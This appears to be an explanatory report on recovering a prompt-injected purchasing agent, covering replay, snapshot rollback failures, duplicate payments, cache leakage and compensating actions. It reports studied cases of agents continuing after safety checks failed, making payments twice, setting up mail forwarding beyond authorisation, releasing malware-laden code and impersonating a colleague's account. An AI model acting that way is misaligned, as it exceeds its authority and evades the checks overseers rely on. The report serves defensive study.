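On day 12, the assistant may have read a supplier's price on a web page that has since changed. If the replay opens the live page, the assistant will save the day 60 price as though it had applied on day 12. A stored copy of the page avoids this, but only if the assistant makes the same requests as before. *Replayable Financial Agents* points out that a list of recorded responses is not enough when the agent makes different requests, and that the replay needs a rule for requests with no recorded response.

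Such requests are likely here because, without the attacker's letter, the assistant has no new account number in its notes. On day 9 it may therefore search an old contract that it never opened the first time. The simplest rule is to pause the replay and let an employee supply the answer. Letting the assistant search the live mailbox would be risky because it might find the letter again.

The company also needs the full text of the inputs, not just a log of each message's time and sender. Complete session logs for 90 days would cover a replay from day −10, but a replay from day −40 would lack the first ten days of inputs, and later records that depended on them might be wrong. Old mail may supply some of the missing inputs, since mail servers often keep messages longer than agents keep session logs.

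Storing everything can take a lot of disk space. Kim and colleagues report that Retro generated about 4 GB of logs a day for a conference website and 100 to 150 GB a day for the heaviest workloads. A 2 TB disk would hold more than a year of the website's logs but only about two weeks of the heaviest. Text logs from a purchasing assistant would presumably be much smaller, so the limit there is more likely to be a retention policy than disk space.

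### People who reacted to the contaminated agent

Yao and colleagues exclude from their guarantee any human message that would have been different without the malicious text. Over 60 days, there may be many such messages.

Suppose an employee reads in the day 28 summary that the packaging supplier has changed banks. She tells the assistant to pay the supplier's subsidiary into the same account, and types out the account number. The company later removes the attacker's letter and replays everything else. Replaying her message puts the false number back into memory, now with a trusted employee as its source.

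The company can find that message by searching the inputs for the number. Other reactions contain nothing to search for. The unpaid supplier might hold back a delivery on day 50, and an employee might tell the assistant to mark the supplier as unreliable and order elsewhere. Without the injection, the company would have paid the supplier, which would have delivered on time. The replay would still restore the bad rating, using only genuine inputs.

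Brown and Patterson's approach of cancelling the user's action and asking the user to decide again suits this problem fairly well. It takes more work with an agent, because someone first has to find the requests that followed from a contaminated answer. Provenance shortens the list of requests to check if it shows which answers used a record derived from the letter, but it won't show that an employee acted on something a colleague had mentioned.

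The company might sort its inputs like this:

| Input since the snapshot | Treatment in the replay |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mail from other suppliers | use unchanged |
| The attacker's letter and anything else from the same sender | leave out |
| Confirmations of payments to the false account | leave out, and keep for investigators |
| Web pages and other tool results | use the stored copy, or have an employee look up the fact |
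| Employees' requests unrelated to the packaging supplier | use unchanged |
| Employees' requests that followed a contaminated answer | ask the employee again |

Even a perfect replay would leave the assistant with some false beliefs. The replay reconstructs a history in which the letter never arrived and the assistant paid the right account on day 9, but the attacker actually has the money and the supplier is still waiting for it. The restored assistant would treat the invoice as settled and might dispute the supplier's next reminder. After the replay, the company therefore has to enter what actually happened, including the fraudulent payments and the unpaid invoices. During the replay, it also has to keep the assistant from sending any of the 70 days' payments a second time.

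## Restoring every part of the system to a consistent state

The snapshot from day −10 probably consists of several files, because different programs save the assistant's memory, working files and conversations, often at different times. Some parts of the system may have no saved copy. If the company restores only some parts, the assistant can still pay the attacker even with a clean memory database.

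### What each kind of snapshot covers

The recovery boundary separates the state that a snapshot restores from the state it leaves unchanged. Wu and colleagues sort agent tools by where this boundary falls. A framework snapshot saves what the agent software manages, such as the conversation and task progress. A workspace snapshot saves the files in a project folder. A machine snapshot saves a whole isolated computer, including its running programs.

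| Part of the system | Framework snapshot (LangGraph, CrewAI) | Workspace snapshot (Hermes, Cline) | Machine snapshot (E2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | yes | Hermes: latest turn only; Cline: optional | if the machine holds it |
| Agent memory | if the framework manages it | if it is a file in the folder | if the machine holds it |
| Search index | rarely | if it is a file in the folder | if the machine holds it |
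| Workspace files | no | yes, within size limits | yes |
| Running processes | no | no | yes |
| Permissions and approvals | only the agent's own copies | only copies in the folder | only copies on the machine |
| Scheduled tasks | pending steps of a workflow | no | those the machine runs itself |
| Cached model state | no | no | only if the model runs there |
| Stores shared with other agents | no | no | rarely |
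| Trained weights and adapters | no | no | only if the machine holds them |

Several rows, such as those on scheduled tasks and adapters, extrapolate from the tools' general design, and a particular installation may differ.

Wu and colleagues model the result of a rollback part by part. In simplified notation, part $i$ of the system ends up in the state

$$x_i=\begin{cases}s_i & \text{if the part is inside the recovery boundary,}\\ r_i & \text{if it is outside,}\end{cases}$$

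where $s_i$ is the state saved in the snapshot and $r_i$ is whatever state the part happens to be in afterwards. A part outside the boundary may have kept running and be newer than the snapshot, or it may have restarted from an older copy. The outside world stays as it is. A company that restores day −10 on day 60 could therefore have a memory from day −10, an index from day 60, working files from an old template and today's bank balance. The assistant has never run in that combination before.

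### Five ways a correct rollback can fail

Wu and colleagues describe five failures that can occur even when the software restores a snapshot perfectly. The examples are theirs.

- Missing parts. An agent checks the settings file for a new release and records that it passed. The snapshot includes the record but not the file. After a crash, the software recreates the file from a template, and the agent uses settings that nobody has checked.
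- Parts from different moments. An agent repairs a security flaw, tests the repair and notes that the tests passed. The rollback restores the conversation from after the tests but the files from before the repair. The agent may then submit the flawed version without testing it.
- A changed outside world. An agent saves a list of current employees who should receive confidential documents, and one of them later leaves. A rollback brings back the old list, and the agent sends documents to a former employee.
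- Different choices on a second run. An agent runs a random selection of tests before a release and finds a defect, but it fails before saving the result. After the rollback, it draws a different selection, misses the defect and lets the release go ahead.
- Forgotten outside effects. An agent asks a cloud service for a new access key. The service creates one, but the agent fails before recording it. After the rollback, the agent asks again and receives a second key. The first key still works, and nobody is keeping track of it.

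The outside world will almost certainly have changed for the purchasing company, since 70 days is long enough for staff to leave and contracts to expire. Vague wording in the notes makes the problem worse. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in agents' saved state whose meaning depended on the circumstances, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". If a note from day −10 calls a supplier's price "current" instead of giving its exact date, the restored assistant will probably take it as the price on day 60.

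### How often the failures occurred

To measure the failures, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five tools, for a total of 1,735 runs. Most were command-line tasks, such as programming and system configuration. After each run, the researchers used the tool's own rollback to restore one randomly chosen checkpoint, then repeated later steps where necessary. They counted a failure only if the affected state could change the task's outcome.

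| Tool | Missing parts | Parts from different moments | Changed outside world | Different choices | Forgotten outside effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

E2B had no internal mismatches because it saves files and running programs together. Hermes and Cline often combined files from one moment with a conversation from another. Hermes undoes only the latest turn of the conversation, and Cline lets the user restore the files or the conversation separately.

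Wu and colleagues warn against reading these results as a security ranking, because the tools save at different points. E2B, for example, doesn't schedule snapshots automatically, so the researchers took one after every tool call. The last column is also a poor guide to the purchasing assistant's risk, because few of the benchmark tasks changed anything in an outside service, whereas the assistant's main job is to order payments.

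Most of these failures were not attacks, but some could be exploited. The researchers picked 30 of them and built an attack on each using a malicious skill file, and all 30 attacks succeeded. They also demonstrated three more elaborate cases:

- Hermes released a program that still contained malware, relying on a security check that only a cleaned version had passed.
- Cline set up mail forwarding on a real mailbox, although the user had authorised it only for a test mailbox.
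- A LangGraph workflow made two payments under one approval.

The attacker did not alter a snapshot or the rollback software in any of these cases.

### Repeated payments and revived approvals

Payment services often use reference numbers to prevent duplicates. If the same request arrives twice with the same number, the service pays once. This works for ordinary programs, which can resend exactly the same request, but a restored agent usually writes a new one.

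In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested restores using a simulated bank and the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B. The agent made a duplicate payment after each of the 10 restores because it gave the second request a new reference number. It made no duplicate payments in 10 runs without a restore.

Single-use approvals have a similar weakness. If someone takes a snapshot after a manager grants an approval but before the agent uses it, restoring that snapshot gives the agent an approval that looks unused. In both trials where the simulated service checked only the approval's digital signature, it accepted the same approval again. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt at reuse. Two trials are very few, but the result is unsurprising because using an approval doesn't change its signature.

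Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, also called ACRFence, that would log every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same thing as a logged one, the agent would receive the old response without repeating the action. If it differed, the system would block it until someone explicitly authorised a new course of action. The researchers have not built or evaluated this defence, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be deceived.

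A simpler approach has been tested more. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent ledger of what each user confirmation has authorised. Before a payment, the ledger looks up the combination of action and confirmation. If that combination already has an entry, the ledger returns the entry instead of issuing a new permit. It marks the entry as in progress before contacting the payment service, and as complete once a receipt arrives. A retry uses the same reference number because the ledger, not the agent, supplies it.

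If a confirmation allows $b$ payments, usually one, the ledger ensures that

$$N_{\text{effect}}\le N_{\text{admit}}\le N_{\text{issue}}\le b,$$

where $N_{\text{issue}}$ is the number of payments the ledger makes available under that confirmation, $N_{\text{admit}}$ the number it lets through and $N_{\text{effect}}$ the number that take place. The first inequality holds only if the payment service recognises a repeated reference number.

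In 10,152 runs with an uncertain outcome, such as a timeout, agents repeated an equivalent request 39.8% of the time. When the action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, they repeated it 58% of the time. Ordinary single-use permits did not help, because each repeated request could obtain a new permit. The ledger blocked all the duplicates. It also prevented duplicates in 12,000 tests where the researchers killed and restarted the software, provided the outside service honoured the reference number.

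The guarantee assumes that nobody rolls back the ledger. Suppose an employee approved an invoice on day −11 and the assistant paid it on day −8. The memory from day −10 shows the invoice as approved and unpaid. If the company restores the ledger to day −10 as well, nothing in its own records will stop a second payment. The ledger must therefore stay at day 60 while the memory is restored to day −10. A company without a ledger can compile a list of completed payments from the payment service before it restarts the assistant.

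Better timing of snapshots can't replace the ledger. In a separate test by Wu and colleagues, 96 workflows suffered a failure between an outside action and the saving of its record. When the agent acted before saving, recovery went wrong in 90 of them. When it saved before acting, recovery went wrong in 93, for example because the agent skipped a payment it had never made.

### Deleted text in the model's cache

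When a language model reads a conversation, it computes intermediate results for each piece of text. A server can keep these results in a KV cache so that the model does not have to process the whole conversation again at the next turn. If the agent software deletes a passage from the conversation but keeps using the old cache, the deleted passage can still affect the model's answer.

*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested this by giving models the same new text with two different caches. The agent had to send a confidential file to an approved finance desk. An earlier passage, which the software had rejected and deleted, named a different recipient. One cache still included that passage, while the other came from the conversation with the passage removed.

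The agent sent the file to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. The wrong recipient's name did not appear in the submitted text in any of the 63 cases, so an operator who read the request would have found nothing suspicious. All 25 errors disappeared when the researchers replaced only the attacker's words with the same amount of neutral text before building the cache, so the cache's length did not cause them.

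Of the seven models, Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B failed in all nine of their cases, and three others never failed. LangGraph's own rollback left the cache in place, and five of the models then failed in 25 of 45 cases. Telling these models to distrust rejected content reduced the failures only to 14.

This problem is fairly narrow because it arises only in software that continues an old session using its retained cache. Servers such as vLLM don't have it because they reuse cached work only for text that appears in the new request. Zhang and Yang could not determine what commercial providers do internally. The purchasing assistant starts each session fresh, so the company can avoid most of the risk by closing every old session before the restore.

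An operator that runs its own server can rebuild the cache for the affected sessions only. If a provider hides its cache, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) suggests resending the whole conversation without any saved server state, or adding new text at the beginning so the old cache no longer matches.

### Models trained on contaminated sessions

The purchasing assistant's model stays fixed, but some companies train their models on past sessions. They may change the model's weights directly or train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes weights and adapters among the places where an earlier session can influence later ones. The survey finds little evidence on how to repair what an agent has derived from a bad record, or on whether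 repairs last once the agent starts learning again.

Suppose the company trained an adapter on day 40, using transcripts from the previous month. Some of those transcripts show the assistant paying the false account. A few examples may not be enough for the model to memorise the number, but they could teach it a more general habit, such as accepting new bank details without checking them. Restoring the memory would not remove this habit, and nobody can search an adapter for an account number as they can search a text file.

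The safest course is to remove the adapter and use the original model. The company can train a new adapter later from transcripts it has checked. It could also return to an older adapter if all of that adapter's training data came from before the onset, which the file's date alone doesn't prove. If the company changed the model's own weights, it needs a copy saved before the contaminated training, or the vendor's original.

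### A memory from day −10 with an index from day 60

Suppose the company restores the assistant's memory database to day −10 but forgets the search index, which runs as a separate service. The memory now has 3,000 records, while the index still has the 4,200 entries it had on day 60. They match as follows:

| Records and index entries | Number | What happens in a search |
|---|---|---|
| In both, with the same text | 2,700 | the search works normally |
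| In both, but edited after day −10 | 200 | the assistant finds the record by its later wording |
| Only in the index | 1,300 | the search fails or returns text that the rollback removed |
| Only in the memory | 100 | the assistant can't find the record |

The 1,300 leftover entries are the most dangerous. Many indexes keep a copy of each record's text, and some agents read that copy directly. The next time an employee asks the assistant to pay the packaging supplier, the assistant may retrieve the note from day 0 and send the money to the attacker's account, even though the note is not in the restored database.

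An index that stores only record numbers causes different problems. The deleted note's number no longer matches any record, so the assistant may report that it has no information about the supplier. If the database numbers its records in sequence, it will eventually give that number to a new record. A search for the packaging supplier could then return a note about office furniture.

The 100 records missing from the index are easier to overlook. The assistant deleted them after day −10, and the index dropped them too. The rollback restores the records but not their index entries. If one of those records were a warning about a supplier, the assistant would behave as though the warning didn't exist.

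An operator could notice the mismatch in several ways:

- The totals differ, at 3,000 records and 4,200 entries. Equal totals would not prove a match, so it is better to compare the record numbers and a fingerprint of each text.
- A search returns something dated after day −10, before anyone has replayed any work.
- A direct search of the index finds the false account number, but a search of the memory database doesn't.
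- The logs fill up with errors about missing records.

The operator should run these searches without the language model, because the model might find the correct account in another record, which would hide the problem.

Shah and Kathrotia propose a more systematic check. After each rollback, the software records which snapshot each part came from, along with the identifiers of the model's session and cache. Comparing these records then shows any part that doesn't match the others. Their design covers files, conversations, memory and the server cache, and the company could add the index. In this example, the record would show "day −10" for the memory and "day 60" for the index.

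The researchers tested their full system of records on 240 runs, half of which had deliberate faults, including incomplete rollbacks. It detected 98.3% of the faulty runs with no false alarms, while a log of tool calls alone detected 16.7%. The researchers chose the faults and wrote the software that looked for them, so the system would probably miss more in ordinary use. But the check for a rollback took about 15 millionths of a second, so there is little reason to leave it out.

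The company can fix the mismatch by deleting the index and building a new one from the restored memory. This is safer than restoring an old copy of the index, which may date from a slightly different time than the restored memory. The company should encode every record with the same model that will encode the assistant's searches.

### An order of restoration

The company should restore source records before anything made from them, and reconnect outside services last. For the purchasing assistant, this order is reasonable:

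1. Keep the mailbox, payment service and task scheduler disconnected, and the agents that share the assistant's memory suspended. Check that no remaining program can write to the memory, because it might copy the planted note back into the restored store.
2. Set aside the records that must stay current: used approvals, completed payments, withdrawn permissions and the audit log. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping approvals and the audit log in a store that the agent can't modify. Check that the restore program won't overwrite them.
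3. Restore the software's configuration and tool descriptions, and select a clean model or adapter. Check that the tool descriptions match the services as they work now, because a service may have changed since day −10.
4. Restore the memory, conversations, skill files and working files from the same set of snapshots. Compare their labels and fingerprints with the backup records.
5. Build a new search index and start new model sessions. Check that the index matches the memory and that no old session can resume.
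6. Withdraw again any permission that the company cancelled after day −10. Review the scheduled tasks individually, because a task created after the onset could contain the planted instruction, and an old one could repeat a finished job.
7. Replay the lost work with outside services still disconnected, then enter the payments that actually took place. Compare the index and memory again, since replay adds new records.
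8. Give the assistant read access first, then let it send mail, and restore its authority to make payments last.

A shared store makes step 4 harder, because restoring it also removes the other agents' work. Zheng and colleagues cite a report from users of the coding tool Cursor that undoing one agent's changes could also undo those of unrelated agents. The company has to choose one restore point for all the agents that use the store, or remove the bad records individually.

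These checks can be out of date by the time the assistant acts. An employee might lose the authority to approve payments an hour after step 6, or the service that verifies bank accounts might stop working. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) found that when a safety check fails, agents sometimes continue without it. When the researchers deliberately made a protective step fail, such as scanning a file before uploading it, agents went on without the protection in 41 of 249 completed runs. With random faults, they did so in 9 of 247. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still finished the task, so the result looked like a success.

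Explaining the problem to the agent did not reliably prevent this. In another experiment, agents planned unprotected actions in 68 runs even after receiving genuine evidence that a check had failed. Ma and colleagues therefore put the checks in separate software that the agent can't bypass. The software blocked every unprotected action in 576 runs, while runs without it had 97 violations. In scripted tests that rechecked authority at the moment of action, it also rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated permission.

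The purchasing company needs the same kind of barrier in front of its payment service. Immediately before each payment, the barrier should confirm that the account is on a human-verified list, that the approval is unused, and that the employee who gave it is still authorized to do so. If it can't complete one of these checks, it should hold the payment.

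## Repairing damage outside the system

After the company restores every part of the assistant to day −10, the attacker still has the money from six payments and copies of 20 order confirmations, and the packaging supplier is still waiting to be paid. The company has to take new actions to repair this damage, and some of it can't be repaired.

### Why a snapshot can't bring back a payment

A rollback does not change the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, writes the result as $(E_s,W_t)$, where $E_s$ is the agent's knowledge at the earlier time $s$ and $W_t$ is the world as the agent's actions have left it at the present time $t$.

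Engineers who work on crash recovery call a related difficulty the output commit problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy et al., 2002) describes it for groups of programs that exchange messages. After a crash, the programs can all return to an earlier state that is consistent between them. But a printer can't undo a printed page, and a cash machine can't retrieve the notes it has handed out. The system therefore has to hold each output until it has saved enough information to recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later. This delays each output briefly.

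The rule assumes that the state behind the output is worth recovering. On day 9, a system that followed it would have saved the assistant's memory, including the planted note, before releasing the payment. After a crash, the saved memory would keep the assistant's records consistent with the bank's. On day 60, however, the company wants to discard the state that the rule protects.

Newer systems have the same limit. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews several and concludes that neither a local transaction nor a replay log is enough on its own to handle outside effects. Each system needs something more, such as a service that recognises repeated requests. One formal proof of correct recovery for the workflow system Durable Functions excludes calls to outside services.

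### Compensating actions

When the company can't erase an action, it may be able to offset it with a new one, such as a refund. This is a compensating action. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, built a recovery method on the idea, for database jobs that run too long to be a single transaction. They split a job into steps $T_1,\dots,T_n$, each of which takes effect at once, and pair the steps with compensations $C_1,C_2,\dots$. If the job fails after step $j$, the database will have run

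$$T_1,\dots,T_j,C_j,\dots,C_1.$$

The compensations run in reverse because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Their airline example shows how compensating for a step differs from restoring a snapshot. If a step reserves a seat, its compensation can subtract one from the number of reservations. It can't restore the earlier number, because other customers may have booked in the meantime. The flight ends up in an acceptable state, but not necessarily its earlier one. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a compensation also need not reverse every outside consequence. For example, someone who found the flight full may already have bought a ticket elsewhere.

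*POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems that adapt the method. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans a workflow and runs them in reverse order if the workflow fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions, which a separate undo agent can reverse. Both rely on a visible failure during the work to trigger the undo. The payment on day 9 went through without an error, so nothing obvious would have prompted either system to reverse it.

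### An edited record, a payment and a secret

Waghmare and Sufi, who classify agents' tool calls by how far someone can undo them, set three conditions for exact restoration. As Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put it in more formal terms:

- there is a full record of the earlier state;
- whoever is responsible for the action can write that state back without anyone else's help;
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

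An effect that meets all three conditions is reversible. It is compensable if a known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent with limited effort, and irreversible if nothing can recall or offset it. Waghmare and Sufi also class an effect as hard to recover from if repairing it needs another person, an outside organisation or unlimited effort.

Some effects are hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. Suppose the assistant changed the packaging supplier's bank details in the accounting system on day 15, and the system kept the old version. Restoring that version would undo the change, but it would also remove a correction that a colleague made to the delivery address in the same record on day 30.

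Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edits to small text files. In all eight trials, restoring the saved original erased changes that another writer had made after the agent's edit. Merging the versions kept the later changes when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line. In the version-control program Git, they tried to undo an agent's change after a contributor had added another on top. The undo command removed the contributor's change from the branch and left the agent's in place.

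The researchers chose these cases to expose problems, so the results don't measure how often such damage happens. The supplier's record is simple to repair. Only the bank account field needs to be restored, after checking that nobody has changed it since.

Payment services offer refunds, but a refund needs the recipient's cooperation, and the attacker won't give it. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund function doesn't by itself make a payment compensable. The company can ask its bank to try to recover the money, but the first payment left 51 days before anyone noticed, so the attacker has probably moved it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has a category for partially compensable actions, which fits a payment better if the bank recovers some of the money.

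The order confirmations cannot be taken back. As UT Austin's teaching slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* put it, "disclosure has no undo". The confirmations contain prices, quantities and supplier names, which the attacker would still know if the messages were deleted.

A leaked access key is easier to deal with than a leaked price. If the assistant had leaked a key, the company could cancel it and issue another, and the attacker's copy would stop working. The company couldn't withdraw whatever the attacker had already read with the key. It would also have to check the restored assistant for the old key, because the day −10 snapshot might contain it. The company can't cancel and reissue a negotiated price, so it can only warn the suppliers concerned and plan as if a stranger knows its terms.

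Irreversible effects may be common. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that agents can connect to. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible. These labels are rough. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, he agreed with 75 of 148 labels, but in 67 of the 73 disagreements his rating was the more pessimistic one. The figures also don't account for how often agents use each tool.

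### Decisions that people made on the assistant's advice

Suppose a web page has led the assistant to treat a software vendor as a trusted source. In week three, a manager asks the assistant to compare three vendors, and it recommends that vendor. The manager thinks it over, discusses it with a colleague and signs a three-year contract by hand.

The assistant never contacted the vendor, so a list of its outward actions doesn't include the contract. Its logs may show a question and an answer, but not that anyone relied on the answer. If the colleague heard the recommendation in a corridor, the logs don't show even that exchange. Classifying tool calls doesn't help either, because answering in a chat isn't a tool call.

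Decisions not to act are even harder to find. If the assistant's ranking left a good supplier off the shortlist, nobody wrote to that supplier, and there is no record of a rejection.

If the company has retrieval logs, it can use them to list every answer that used a planted record or a record derived from one. It can then ask the restored assistant the same questions. Where the new answer is materially different, someone should explain the error to the employee who asked and find out what they did with the advice. A general notice that "some answers may have been inaccurate" would help little, because few people remember which answers they relied on.

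Some of these decisions can be offset by later action. The company may be able to end the contract early for a fee, but a correction may not fully change the manager's opinion of the other two vendors. The restored assistant can make things worse if it learns about the contract during replay and treats it as evidence that the vendor is good.

### Building a list of affected actions

To decide what to repair, the company needs an inventory of everything the assistant did outside its own system. The assistant's own log is a poor basis for it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that agent frameworks often don't record which outside effects they have already released. A compromised agent might also be able to edit its log. It is better to begin with the records of the services that carried out the actions:

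1. Collect every action made with the assistant's credentials from the payment service, the mail server and the accounting system. The period should begin at the restore point, day −10, because the contamination may have started before day 0.
2. Compare these actions with the assistant's tool log. An action that appears only in the service's records may have come from a background job or from someone with a stolen key. An action that appears only in the tool log may have failed, but *Evidence-Guided Recovery* cautions that an error message alone doesn't prove that nothing happened.
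3. Mark each action whose session loaded a planted or derived record, along with any action that contains a known malicious detail, such as the false account number. If the retrieval logs are missing, every action that concerns the packaging supplier is a suspect.
4. Look for things that should have happened and didn't. No log of actions contains the payments that the real supplier never received. The company can find them by comparing the invoices due with the payments that reached the right account.
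5. Give each entry a class, a remedy and a person responsible, and start with the entries for which time matters most.

| Affected action | Outside evidence | Class | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the false account, day 9 | payment service's statement | compensable only if someone returns the money | ask the bank to recover it; pay the real supplier |
| Change of bank details, day 15 | accounting system's history | reversible if nobody has changed that field since | restore the one field |
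| Supplier summary sent to five employees, day 28 | mail server | compensable in part | send a correction; ask what they decided |
| Copies of 20 order confirmations | mail server | irreversible | block the address; warn the suppliers |

The list of outside changes to repair may be far shorter than the session logs. Wang and Wen describe an agent in a simulated software company that was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The log has 201 events, but only the renamed account and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and restoring the agent would have left both in place.

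Better records would make the third step much easier. *Always-On Agents* proposes linking every action to the memory records that led to it, so that someone who later discovers a bad record has a limited set of actions to check. According to the survey, the public documentation of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude Code describes ways to inspect or delete memories, but such products rarely let users trace an outside action to the memory behind it.

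Shah and Kathrotia specify that the record of each action should include the time, who or what was acting, the approval that allowed the action, how often the agent had used that approval, and hashes of the input and output text. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, so changing a record later makes it stop matching the hash in the next one. They cite a test of existing agent logs, which rarely included approvals and never included times. Their design misses anything the agent does through an unlogged channel, which is another reason to consult the outside services.

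### 162 repairs out of 200

In this invented case, the inventory has 200 affected actions. The company reverses all 120 reversible ones. It succeeds with 42 of the 60 compensable ones, a rate of 70%, and can do nothing about the 20 irreversible ones. That makes

$$120+0.7\times 60=162$$

repairs, or 81% of the total. The amounts of money look very different.

| Actions | Number | Repaired | Loss from each | Total loss | Loss repaired |
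|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to records (reversible) | 120 | 120 | 50 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Mistaken orders and notices (compensable) | 54 | 42 | 500 | 27,000 | 21,000 |
| Payments to the attacker (compensable in principle) | 6 | 0 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 0 |
| Copied order confirmations (irreversible) | 20 | 0 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 162 | | 193,000 | 27,000 |

The company has repaired 81% of the actions but only 14% of the loss. The other 38 actions account for 166,000.

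Suppose instead that it recovers three of the payments and fails on three more of the orders. The number of repairs is still 162, but the repaired loss rises to 85,500, or 44%. In the first few days, staff time is therefore probably better spent on the bank than on tidying up records, even though repairing records is quick and certain to succeed.

The 2,000 for each copied confirmation is the least reliable figure in the table. A leaked price may cost the company nothing, or it may lose the company a contract a year later without anyone learning why. The company can at least report the share of actions it has repaired separately from its estimate of the remaining loss.

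### Recording how to undo each change

Very little research on agents with lasting memory deals with this kind of repair. The survey *Always-On Agents* distinguishes three operations called rollback. Internal rollback restores a stored fact or summary. Workflow rollback compensates for a task that stopped partway. External rollback undoes an effect that has already reached the outside world, such as a payment. Of the 435 works in the survey, 27 include at least one of these. The survey gives no separate figure for external rollback but describes it as rarer still. The share of works with any kind of rollback rose from none before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026. The survey doesn't claim that its collection is complete, so the exact percentages matter less than how low they are.

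One of the more developed systems is by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*. It saves an agent's files and running programs, and also places a program called a proxy between the agent and outside services. When the agent changes a database, the proxy does the following:

1. It copies the rows that are about to change.
2. It makes the change.
3. It notes which rows the change affected or added.
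4. It adds the means of reversing the change to an undo log.

The first three steps form a single transaction, so the database can't accept the change without keeping what is needed to undo it. In a rollback, Planarian runs the compensations in reverse order and then restores the agent's files and programs. The proxy refuses any request it can't make compensable.

On 50 database tasks, Planarian added only 3% to the total time, even though it saved a snapshot after every request. Each database request took about 1.3 times as long, but an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Guo and colleagues tested recovery from mistakes and failed attempts, but not from planted instructions, and the design has several gaps in handling those.

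The working version can undo only database changes. If the company applied the refusal rule to everything, the purchasing assistant could never pay an invoice or send an email.

Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent can see or change. That may be true for the few minutes of a task, but not for 60 days. Restoring the saved row for the packaging supplier would erase the colleague's new delivery address, just as in the file tests. Running the whole undo log back to day −10 would also cancel two months of legitimate changes. The company would have to pick out the compensations for the affected actions and compare each with the current record. The undo log would also have to reach back to the onset, so the company would need to keep it as long as the snapshots.

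Planarian leaves the agent's conversation in place after a rollback so that the agent can learn from what went wrong. After a prompt injection, the conversation may contain the attacker's text, so the operator should start a new session.

Someone or something also has to decide when to run a compensation. Planarian lets the agent request a rollback, which is unwise when the agent has been compromised. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) proposes a separate program that works from a log and follows fixed rules. Tools declare in advance which action compensates for which, so the program doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. *Agent libOS* requires separate authorisation for any compensation, which is sensible because a refund is itself a payment, and an attacker could pose as a customer who is owed one.

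### Holding actions for approval

It is easier to stop an irreversible action than to make up for it. *Cordon* (2026) treats all the steps of a task as one transaction, with a check before anything irreversible happens. The check can consider the planned effects together instead of judging each tool call separately. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system that reduced irreversible mistakes by holding outside actions in a buffer until it had validated them. Neither approach can help with an action that has already been released, a limit that Guo and colleagues also point out.

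To estimate what approvals would catch and how often they would interrupt work, Waghmare and Sufi applied their software's rules to 2,158 recorded benchmark runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The software requires a person's approval before any action that is not exactly reversible. Once a session has read any data, the software also treats sending anything out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

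In 29 of the runs, an attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The software would have paused at that action in all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have paused in 18. The software would have paused in the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out.

In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that completed their task would have needed no approval. At the same rate, a purchasing assistant with ten sessions a day would make about 16 requests a day, or 945 in 60 days.

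Six of those 945 would be the payments to the attacker. Each would show the right supplier, the right amount and a genuine invoice, so a busy employee would probably approve all six. The UT Austin slides warn that approval prompts fail when people get tired of them. The figure of 29 out of 29 doesn't reflect this problem because it counts pauses, not refusals.

The approval request would be more useful if it showed where the account number came from. An employee who sees only "Pay this invoice?" may simply approve it, but a warning that the account changed on day 0 because of an email would give them something to check. The company could also ask for approval only when a payment would go to an account for the first time. The employee would then see one unusual request about the packaging supplier instead of six that look routine.

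### Why a delay of a few hours doesn't help

Some mail programs hold each message for a short time so the sender can cancel it. The company could do the same with all the assistant's outward actions. This delay works well for a mistake that someone notices immediately, but a planted instruction may go unnoticed for weeks.

If the actions are spread evenly over a dwell time $d$, and the software holds each one for a time $h$, the share that the company can still cancel on the day of detection is

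$$\frac{h}{d}.$$

For the 200 actions over 60 days, the results are as follows:

| Time for which the software holds each action | Actions that the company can still cancel on day 60 |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | about 1 |
| 1 day | about 3 |
| 1 week | about 23 |
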